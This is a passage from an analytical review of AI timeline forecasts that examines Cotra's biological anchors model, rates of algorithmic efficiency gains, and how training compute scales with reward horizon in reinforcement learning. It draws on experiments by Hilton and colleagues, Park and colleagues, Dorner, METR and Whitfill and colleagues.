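Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving times explains only part of the error. The ImageNet halving time of 16 months implies that efficiency grows just 1.7-fold a year. About 70% of the difference between her rate and Epoch AI's, measured in halvings per year, was there before she made any adjustment. Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy being too easy a target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's figures only partly support this. The choice of field may matter more, since Hernandez and Brown found much faster progress in translation.

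The threefold figure is uncertain too. It comes from the regression that Whitfill criticized, and some narrower estimates, such as Byrnes's for the core learning algorithm of language models, are closer to Cotra's rates. But a forecast of when AI will become affordable should also include better data and savings that grow with scale, and most estimates that include them give much faster rates than hers.

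None of this tests whether long-horizon training improves faster. Epoch AI's figure comes mainly from models trained to predict the next token, which is about as short as horizons get, so it is evidence against her three-year halving time for short horizons but has little bearing on her two-year halving time for long ones. If the short-horizon rate were corrected to threefold a year and the ratio between the two rates stayed the same, long-horizon efficiency would grow about fivefold a year, but there is no evidence for that number.

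Her limits on total improvement would also need to change, or the forecast with corrected rates would soon include no further algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, short-horizon training would reach its limit of two orders of magnitude in just over four years, by early 2024, and long-horizon training would reach its limit of four by mid-2028.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. But Crox had also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective operations, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a small share of AI research. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date only from about 2040 to late 2034. So the starting estimate, which in Cotra's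 model depends heavily on the horizon, seems to matter about as much as the rates.

Alexander argues that Cotra's short-horizon band is ruled out because METR's tests show that models can handle tasks that take people seconds or even hours, yet they still aren't transformative. This confuses METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model, with Cotra's effective horizon, which describes its training. A model that learned mostly from next-token prediction and could complete day-long tasks would be evidence that short training horizons are enough.

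He also thinks the choice of horizon hardly matters in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. He has a point about the average, since by his account the result barely changes if you keep only the case of a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. But Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon estimates are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take almost 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about seven years at 10.7-fold.

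Another comparison comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, with 169 participants, 80 of them forecasters with strong records. One question asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030. If the old trend continued, efficiency would reach about 380 times AlexNet's by 2024 and 9,800 times by 2030. Some forecasters doubted that this pace could last, and one noted that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public list of efficient methods.

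Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the strong forecasters' median answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, while Cotra's own inputs had given 46% by 2050. Slowing the rate of algorithmic progress to allow for the difference between narrow and general tasks had little further effect. The limits on total improvement may partly explain this, because a somewhat slower rate still reaches them well before 2100.

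### Objections to the method

Other critics questioned how Cotra built the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that she had put her effort into the wrong inputs and based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. He also objected that using a single value for each halving time made the forecast too confident. Using a range of values would have given more weight to early dates and shown how sensitive the model was to this input.

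David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, objects to the starting point. To estimate how far AI falls short of the brain, Cotra compared other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they don't describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular. This matters because the model subtracts progress from 2020 onward. At Cotra's rates, someone using the same method in 2000 would have started from a similar figure, subtracted 20 years of progress, and arrived at a 2020 requirement 100 to 1,000 times lower.

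The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had a much higher opinion of the framework. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, although he thought its 2020 compute estimates were too high. He summarized its rate as about a tenfold fall in required compute per decade, or a halving every three years, and worried that progress would be faster. He later recalled that changing each input to a value he considered more accurate gave him a median of around 2030.

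Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the report's earliest critics, took this as a sign that the method was unsound. He argued that if people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same model, they probably start from an intuition and then look for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. A reader of Alexander's review similarly suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander thought this unlikely, because Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from in 2020.

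According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, estimate the compute needed for human-level AI by Cotra's method and also account for AI systems speeding up research. If long-horizon training needs much less compute than her formula implies, their estimates, like hers, could be too high.

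## Theory and experiments on horizon length in reinforcement learning

In Cotra's formula, doubling the effective horizon doubles the training compute. Reinforcement learning researchers can test this by setting the horizon and measuring how much practice a program needs. In the cleanest experiment so far, a longer horizon increased the practice needed, but far less than proportionally. Studies that track efficiency over time have never varied the horizon on its own, so they provide little evidence on whether the extra compute needed for a long horizon falls faster or slower than other compute requirements.

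### Why late rewards cost samples

Suppose a waiter wants to know whether customers tip more when he recommends the fish. If he sees the tip from each table, he can compare tables. If he sees only the night's total, it also includes tips from the other 29 tables he served. A recommendation to one table still adds the same amount of money, but the variance is 30 times as large. Averaging n observations divides the variance by n, so he needs about 30 times as many observations to be equally sure.

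Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In the policy gradient method, a common approach, a program (the agent) tries an action, and the algorithm makes that action more likely if the rewards within the horizon are better than expected. With a horizon of 100 steps, luck or other actions may have produced most of those rewards. Their effects cancel out over many attempts, but they add noise to each update of the network, so the algorithm has to average over more samples. A sample is one step of interaction between the agent and its environment.

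### Reading digits with an adjustable horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this cost on a task whose horizon they could change without changing anything else. The agent sees an image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and has to name the digit. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the next digit is chosen at random, regardless of the agent's answer.

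Every reward in this task therefore arrives at once. The researchers made the algorithm behave as if rewards might arrive late, by giving each action credit for later rewards as well. They set the discount factor γ from the horizon h:

γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)

They trained networks at ten horizons between 1 and 256, with about 34 million digits per run. The largest network had 512 times as many parameters as the smallest.

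Because the digits are independent, all the later rewards are pure noise, and their combined variance is easy to work out. If V is the variance of a single reward, it is

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × V = ¼ (h + 1/h − 2) × V

| Horizon h | Discount factor γ | Variance added by later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.56 V |
| 16 | 0.88 | 3.5 V |
| 64 | 0.97 | 15.5 V |
| 256 | 0.99 | 63.5 V |

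At longer horizons, each fourfold increase in h adds about four times as much noise. Every update also has some noise that would be there at any horizon, so the total variance is a fixed part plus a part that grows almost in proportion to h. Using twice as many samples per update exactly offsets twice the variance. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be roughly

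samples needed = a + b·h

Here a is the amount of training needed to learn the task when each reward counts only for the action just before it, and b is the extra training needed for each step of horizon. Both depend on the network and the target accuracy.

Hilton and colleagues derived this informally for the simplest policy gradient algorithm and tested it with a variant of PPO, a more advanced method of the same kind. The number of digits the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy followed the formula closely, though the fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the agent needed fewer digits as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to badly chosen settings, perhaps the learning rate schedule.

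Training compute rose much more slowly than the horizon. The paper gives equations for the compute that a network of a given size needs to train efficiently at each horizon. By these equations, networks of about 62,000 to 990,000 parameters need only two to five times as much compute at h = 256 as at h = 1, which implies that a was roughly 70 to 200 times as large as b. This estimate is rough because efficient runs at different horizons need not end at the same accuracy, and the larger networks at long horizons had too little training for a reliable fit.

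Cotra's formula has no equivalent of a. According to the digit experiment, multiplying by horizon length, as she does, is approximately right only when the horizon is long enough for b·h to be much larger than a. Hilton and colleagues conclude that their result supports and refines her framework, but say it is unclear whether a becomes negligible for any realistic task.

### What a difference in rates would require

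Suppose a = 100 and b = 1, which are invented values. The table shows how total compute changes if researchers halve one part of it or both.

| Horizon h | Cost today | After halving a and b | After halving only b | After halving only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 5,050 | 5,100 | 10,050 |

Halving both a and b halves the compute needed at every horizon, while halving only b reduces it by 0.5% at h = 1 and by almost half at h = 10,000. Long-horizon training would therefore improve faster than short-horizon training only if researchers reduced b faster than a.

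Cotra's two rates fit this model if a halves every three years and b every two. With the invented values, the compute needed at h = 1 would at first halve about every three years, and the compute needed at h = 10,000 about every two. The gap between these halving times would slowly narrow, because b·h would shrink faster than a. After 40 years, a and b·h would be equal at h = 10,000, and the halving time there would have lengthened to 2.4 years.

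A better network or optimizer probably lowers both a and b, which would make the compute needed fall at the same rate for every horizon. Methods that assign credit more precisely should mainly lower b. One such method already existed in 2023. The technique Hilton and colleagues used to assign credit has a second setting, λ, that can concentrate credit on the most recent actions, but they deliberately chose the value at which it has no effect.

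All the extra training that a longer horizon required in the digit task was avoidable, because anyone who knew that rewards arrive immediately would set h to 1. That doesn't work when consequences are delayed, because an algorithm with a short horizon can't learn from rewards that arrive beyond that horizon.

The experiment measured a and b for one family of algorithms at one time. It did not measure how fast either was falling, so its results are equally compatible with faster, slower or identical progress at long horizons.

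### When actions have consequences

The digit task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent's answer has no effect on the next digit, whereas in most tasks an action changes what happens later, so later rewards are part of the evidence about whether the action was good. The agent also never has to search for a reward, since random guessing earns one about every ten digits.

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on a one-on-one version of Dota 2, which has both problems. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with h = 1. For comparison, earlier research on models that generate text and images found that images needed about 20 times as much training as text. Hilton and colleagues think a longer horizon is a plausible reason for the large gap between Dota and digits.

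Horizon length is probably only part of the reason. If a were 70 to 200 times b in Dota too, the horizon would have to be over 140,000 steps to raise the compute needed 2,000-fold, and OpenAI's system makes only about 20,000 moves in a full 45-minute game. But Dota differs from reading digits in many other ways, so the ratio of a to b need not be the same. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the relevant horizon is the delay between whatever the agent is currently learning and the reward for it. This delay may grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to skills with slower feedback.

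*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a "combination lock" with a row of positions and two buttons at each. The right button moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. An agent that pressed buttons at random would get through a 10-step lock about once in 1,000 attempts, and through a 256-step lock about once in 10⁷⁷. If the agent gets useful feedback only by reaching the end, the compute needed to find a first reward by blind search grows exponentially with the horizon, and a + b·h is far too low an estimate.

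Park and colleagues avoided the search problem by training on recorded data that covered every position evenly. A long horizon still caused trouble because the algorithm they tested, DQN, estimates each position's distance from the goal by adding one step to its estimate for the next position. An error in one estimate passes to the estimate for the position before it, so on a lock with 4,096 positions, errors can build up along a chain of about 4,096 estimates. Another version of DQN updates each estimate from the position 64 steps ahead, which cuts the chain to 64 estimates.

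The researchers trained both versions on locks of 256 to 4,096 positions. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the locks got longer. Its estimates were also much less accurate overall, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped it little or not at all.

This is direct evidence that the benefit of an algorithm can depend on the horizon. It doesn't give a rate of progress, because researchers have known about multi-step updates for decades and the experiment compared performance, not the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. Horizon also wasn't the only thing that varied, since a longer lock has more correct buttons to memorize, although that applies equally to both versions.

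The same paper reports larger experiments with simulated robots. Each agent learned from up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times as many as in a typical study of this kind. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at the hardest, which involves moving several cubes one after another. One method still failed at that task with a network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train. The same methods worked on versions with fewer objects.

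Shortening the horizon helped much more. Adding multi-step updates to one standard method, with the same network, often improved both its final performance and how much it gained from extra data. The paper's own method, SHARSA, first picks an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. It was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

In such cases a halving time may not exist. If the old method can't reach the target with any amount of compute available to researchers, they can't calculate how many times less compute the new method needs. The measured saving would be modest on a task with one cube and undefined on a task with many cubes.

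Newer tests use language models as agents. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) kept the rules and the reasoning the same and changed only the number of actions a task required. Longer tasks alone made training unstable, and shortening the horizon made it more stable. But methods designed for long tasks don't always help most on them. In *SERO* (2026), a new training method raised success on familiar household tasks by eight percentage points when the plan had five steps or fewer, and by almost nothing when it had seven or more. On unfamiliar tasks, it gained six points on the shorter plans and four on the longer ones. All of these plans are short, and the results for the longest ones are noisy.

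### Progress on Go and Dota 2

For evidence about trends, one has to turn to studies that compare algorithms from different dates. Hernandez and Brown included two games with delayed rewards alongside their ImageNet measurements. DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared about a year after AlphaGo Zero and took 4.4 times less compute for its whole training run. It also matched the older system's strength at Go after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The saving is therefore

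4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 8

which is three halvings in a year, or one every four months.

In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the professional Dota 2 team OG. Two months later, a second version that OpenAI trained from scratch reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. This corresponds to a halving time of 25 days for the compute needed.

This figure is an unreliable measure of the rate of algorithmic progress. The original training lasted ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks and OpenAI repeatedly rebuilt the network without restarting training. The second run used the final network and a fixed version of the game. Much of the fivefold saving came from avoiding these changes during training, and Hernandez and Brown say the share due to the rule changes is hard to determine. Spreading the saving over the year since the original training began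 would give a halving time of about five months.

Both records are short, but Hernandez and Brown calculate that Go would need only another threefold gain over the next five years, and Dota a fivefold gain, to beat the ImageNet rate over the whole period. Progress in both games could therefore slow sharply after the early gains and still look fast on average.

Even taken at face value, the results for the two games don't show that delayed rewards go with faster progress. Translation models get feedback on every word, yet translation improved about as fast as Go. It also improved far faster than ImageNet, where feedback is just as immediate. AlphaZero's feedback isn't all delayed either, because its network learns from its own search as well as from the result of each game.

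### Doubling times for sample efficiency

In a broader survey, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) collected published training curves for 57 Atari video games and a range of simulated bodies that learn to move. Dorner used the curves to find how many samples each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. An algorithm that needs half as many samples has twice the sample efficiency. Dorner then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each date.

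On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, an algorithm from 2015, and every 18 months when it was the score of C51, a stronger algorithm from 2017. Progress was uneven, with hardly any in 2016, and by the end of Dorner's survey the best result for the full set of games was two years old.

For simulated bodies, Dorner's estimates ranged from 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and from 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. The table lists these results beside Hernandez and Brown's.

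| Task | When feedback arrives | What the study counts | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | At once | Compute | 16 to 17 months |
| English–French translation | At once | Compute | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | At the end of the game, plus search at each move | Compute | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | Seconds to minutes later | Compute | 25 days |
| Atari games | Varies by game | Samples | 10 to 18 months |
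| Simulated bodies, exact positions | Mostly at each step | Samples | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated bodies, images | Mostly at each step | Samples | 4 to 9 months |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the horizon. The most useful one is between the two groups of tasks with simulated bodies, because the tasks are similar and their rewards arrive about equally soon. The average doubling time was 11 months with exact positions and five months with images. That ratio is larger than the one between Cotra's two rates, and the horizon can hardly explain it. Dorner points out that the image tasks only became a standard test in 2018, so the trend is short, and that many of the researchers working on them were specifically trying to use fewer samples.

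The survey also gives little information about the games with the rarest rewards, because its Atari results use the median score over all 57 games, which can rise without any progress on the hardest ones. Dorner expected doubling times to vary even more if a study included tasks where rewards are hard to find.

Some of these trends must end soon. In one task, where a simulated figure learns to walk from images, sample efficiency doubled every five months. If that continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. Hilton and colleagues estimated very roughly that even an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota practice as a person to reach the same level.

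### Samples and compute

Training on fewer samples doesn't always reduce compute. An algorithm can learn from fewer samples by updating the network more often on each one. Researchers who adjusted an Atari algorithm called Rainbow in this way cut the number of samples it needed more than tenfold. But Dorner reports that one such version used 32 times as much compute per sample, so it reduced total compute only if it cut the number of samples more than 32-fold.

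Dorner thinks this case is extreme. Most of the other improvements added much less compute per sample, and the versions of DQN that dominate the Atari comparison all had networks of the same size. For those versions, sample efficiency is probably a reasonable proxy for compute efficiency, though nobody has checked by counting operations.

Whether samples or compute matter more depends on how expensive the environment is. Hilton and colleagues write the total cost of training as proportional to

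(N + Nₑ) × E

where N is the number of parameters in the network, E is the number of samples, and Nₑ is the cost of running the environment for one step, expressed as the size of a network that would cost the same. Suppose a new method needs half as many samples but twice as much network compute for each one. If the environment costs nothing to run, the method saves nothing. If the environment costs nine times as much as the network, the total falls from 10 units to 5.5.

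Atari games are close to the first case, because computers can run them very fast. Between about 2015 and 2019, the largest projects increased training from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of play to almost 48 years. Because the games ran so fast, researchers had little reason to limit practice. Dorner estimates that roughly half of the progress in top Atari scores came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per sample.

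Many long real-world tasks are closer to the second case. A robot moves slowly and can break, and a business decision may take months to play out, so sample efficiency could matter more there than compute. Dorner suggests that such agents may often learn from existing records, as Park and colleagues' agents did. He expects slower long-run progress there, because an agent that learns only from records gains nothing from better ways of exploring. If so, the doubling times in the table are too optimistic for some of the tasks where late feedback matters most.

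### The dispute over the horizon length hypothesis

Researchers also disagree about whether horizon length is useful for predicting training compute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines the claim that training compute is proportional to a task's horizon times some power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. The feedback loop takes less than a second for balancing a pole on your hand and months or years for running a company. Under this hypothesis, a model of the same size could need up to 100 million times as much compute to learn to run a company as to learn to balance a pole.

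The researcher tentatively concludes that nobody can use the hypothesis to forecast compute in practice. One problem is that developers can do most of the training on tasks with quick feedback, much as Cotra expected, so multiplying the compute for the whole run by the longest horizon gives far too high an estimate. Another is that nobody knows how to divide a job such as running a company into short tasks, or how much weight to give each one.

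The other problem is measuring how data needs grow with model size. Theory gives some reason to expect them to grow in direct proportion, an exponent of 1, and the most careful study of language models found that they do, but measurements for other tasks vary widely. A commenter read the researcher's chart as showing exponents from 0.3 to 1.6, and calculated that Cotra's model would need about 10⁷ pieces of feedback at the low end and 10²⁴ at the high end, compared with about 10¹⁴ at her own exponent of 0.8.

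The researcher replied that the true exponent is more likely than not to be 1 and that many of the odd values probably come from flawed experiments. But if leading laboratories can get the exponent wrong, measuring the horizon's separate effect will be at least as hard as measuring the exponent. The researcher recommended keeping Cotra's wide range of horizons but leaning toward the shorter ones, because researchers have often found ways to turn long tasks into short ones. The commenter agreed, and said this was a large part of why they expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did.

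The digit experiment gives each side some support. The amount of training needed rose with the horizon as theory predicts, but the fixed part of it, a, was so large that multiplying by the horizon would have given badly wrong estimates across the whole range tested. The exponent may also vary with the horizon. The most efficient network size grew with compute to the power 0.80 at h = 1 and 0.66 at h = 256, although Hilton and colleagues think too little training at the longer horizons explains at least part of this difference. Park and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the added difficulty of long horizons may be avoidable, but they say nobody has yet turned this work into a practical method for large networks.

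The Epoch researcher proposes a fairly simple experiment, training on one task with several different reward delays. This would show how much compute a longer horizon adds with current methods. Measuring how fast that amount falls would require repeating the experiment with algorithms from several different years and estimating a and b for each.

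## Evidence from language-model agents on long tasks

The best-known measure of language models' progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which has grown from about a second for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. The models behind this growth also used more and more training compute, so the trend doesn't give a halving time for the compute needed to train them. Whitfill and two colleagues have tried to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, but they assume in their model that better algorithms help equally with short and long tasks.

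### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent is a model with software tools that let it act, and a task's length is the time it takes a person. METR estimates most of these times by paying experienced professionals to work as fast as they can and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at any task length.

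GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) revised its test in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. On the revised test, the horizon doubled every 6.5 months over the whole period, but every 4.3 months for models released since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish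 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed how long those would take a person. The doubling time of the horizon is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. He couldn't rule out that METR had given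 the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. A METR researcher who helped write the original paper reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. He adds that developers can also train models on anything a computer can grade. They do so extensively, so it is hard to write a test that doesn't overstate how well the models do on other kinds of work.

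### Long tasks without late feedback

A one-week time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person a week. It doesn't imply that the model learned from feedback that arrived a week late, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and they get feedback as they work. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A person may need all afternoon, but the result of each fix is visible almost at once.

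An agent can also learn most of the necessary skills from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, so a model with a long time horizon could have a short effective horizon in Cotra's sense. The reverse is also possible. For example, salting a ham takes minutes, but it takes months to find out whether it was done well.

### One efficiency multiplier for every task

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the equation

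Y = F(A · C)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A · C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. If F is a power law with exponent γ, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm.

They use a standard economic model of research to explain how A grows:

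dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments both take a fixed share of a developer's total research compute, it follows that

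growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if developers increase compute half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families each include several sizes trained in the same way. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A single slope for both explained 91% of the variation within each set of results, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced size against training text. The lines flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. The slope was about 0.45, so with algorithms fixed, making the horizon ten times longer takes about 160 times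 as much compute.

The model's main use is to forecast what happens if spending slows. OpenAI's projections imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. On those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The model's assumption that only compute limits research rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI researchers replace human ones. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45%.

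The equations also give a rate of algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ γ) − growth of C

For the models METR had tested, this comes to 1.265 a year. Efficiency therefore grew 3.5-fold a year, and the compute needed for a fixed time horizon halved every 6.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. Unlike the older regression on language models, this estimate includes post-training. Its weak point is γ, which comes from only two model families, neither of which reasons at length before answering. The estimate also depends on how fast horizons grow. If they doubled every 3.6 months, as the newer estimate has it, and compute grew as before, the formula would give a halving time of about two months.

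None of this tests whether the halving time depends on the length of the task. Solving the first equation for compute gives

C = F⁻¹(Y) ÷ A

According to the fitted slope, a 100-hour horizon takes about 25,000 times as much compute as a one-hour horizon. But a year of progress multiplies A by 3.5, which divides both compute requirements by 3.5. The halving time is the same at every horizon because the model uses the same A for all of them.

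If newer algorithms helped more with long tasks, the time horizon would rise more steeply with compute in a newer model family than in an older one. The slopes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were similar, but the two families came out two months apart in 2024, so there was hardly any algorithmic progress between them to measure. The comparison also provides little evidence about long tasks, since even GPT-5, a year later, had a time horizon of only a little over two hours.

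### Measuring the fall at several horizons

A better test would measure the least training compute needed to reach each of several fixed time horizons, such as ten minutes, two hours and 16 hours, at several dates. The trend in the best models can't provide this, because for each horizon it includes only the date and compute of the first model to reach it. The studies that tracked compute at fixed benchmark scores found no clear pattern by difficulty, but harder questions aren't necessarily longer tasks.

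METR's existing measurements are probably too imprecise to show whether the compute needed falls faster for long tasks than for short ones. If the compute needed for short tasks halved every eight months and the compute for long tasks halved every 5.3 months (the same ratio as between Cotra's two rates), they would fall 8-fold and 23-fold over two years, a 2.8-fold difference. At a slope of 0.45, a twofold error in a model's time horizon becomes a 4.6-fold error in the compute needed for a fixed horizon, enough to hide that difference. METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for the newest models. The record for long tasks is also short, since the first model with a measured horizon of around 12 hours appeared only in early 2026.

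Researchers could avoid some of these problems by training copies of one pretrained model with the reinforcement learning methods of 2024, 2025 and 2026 on tasks of several lengths, and recording how much compute each copy needs to reach a fixed success rate. The tasks would have to be equally easy to grade. To include gains from pretraining, they would have to repeat the experiment with older and newer pretrained models and count the pretraining compute.

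### Reasons to expect faster progress on long tasks

Developers have spent years making pretraining efficient but have only recently begun to train language models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, so many simple improvements may remain. Kim and colleagues found instability on longer tasks, which suggests that the usual methods still work poorly for them.

Better pretraining could also save more compute on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a task has several steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and the agent is rewarded only for finishing. The table shows the average number of attempts the agent would need per success if better pretraining raised its reliability at each step from 90% to 95%.

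| Steps in the task | Attempts per success at 90% | Attempts per success at 95% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.06-fold |
| 20 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 3-fold |
| 100 | 38,000 | 170 | 220-fold |

Training with immediate feedback accounts for all of the improvement, which makes the longest task practical but hardly matters for the shortest. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the actual savings should be smaller. Pretraining may also improve slowly at teaching the skills that matter most for difficult projects. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a March 2026 assessment by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

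Some recent gains may also be impossible to repeat. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then increases that amount until it equals pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning compute grows 99-fold, while total compute only roughly doubles. If the model becomes much better at long tasks, a study that counts total training compute will record a large fall in the compute needed, but the developer can't make the same change again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, predicted for a similar reason that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending. The doubling time that METR reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

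### Reasons to expect slower progress

Long attempts give very little feedback for the compute they use. If an agent learns only whether it passed or failed, and its chance of passing is p, the average information in the result is

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit when the agent passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. Suppose a short attempt uses 10,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, while a long one uses a million tokens and succeeds once in 100 attempts. The short attempts then provide 100 bits per million tokens and the long ones provide 0.08, about 1,200 times less. Pretraining on a million tokens corrects the model a million times.

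Developers can recover part of this loss by choosing long tasks that the model already completes about half the time, which leaves a 100-fold difference in this example. Grading each attempt on many separate tests can reduce the difference further. A few bits may also be enough if the model learned the skills in pretraining and only has to learn when to use them. But the calculation describes how much compute long tasks need at one point in time. That amount would fall faster if researchers kept finding ways to get more information from each attempt, or if they reduced b faster than a in the a + b·h law.

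Experiments on long tasks also take longer. If a training attempt takes an hour, researchers can run over 8,000 rounds of attempts in a year, one after another, but if it takes a week they can run only 52. Each round can include many attempts at once, but researchers have to wait for the round to end before using its results to design the next. Redwood Research also doubts that developers can generally provide enough resources for reinforcement learning in which an agent uses as many as it would in real work. For example, an agent that manages large experiments would need a large experiment for every attempt. Redwood Research thinks skills might carry over from tasks that need fewer resources, in which case developers could avoid much of this resource use.

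One can examine both sides by applying Whitfill and colleagues' equation for A separately to methods for long tasks. New methods start with a low A, so A grows quickly at first, then slows to λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. They estimate that this slowdown takes months when compute grows as fast as it has recently. If each experiment needs 100 times as much compute, researchers can run only a hundredth as many, so A grows slowly at first but later returns to the same rate. If λ and β are the same for short and long tasks, neither the novelty of the methods nor a fixed increase in compute per experiment has a lasting effect on the halving time.

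Progress would be slower on long tasks in the long run if experiments kept needing more compute as developers aimed for longer horizons, or if researchers had to wait for something that compute can't speed up, such as a company's yearly results. The equation leaves out this waiting because compute is its only input.

### When a task is easy to check

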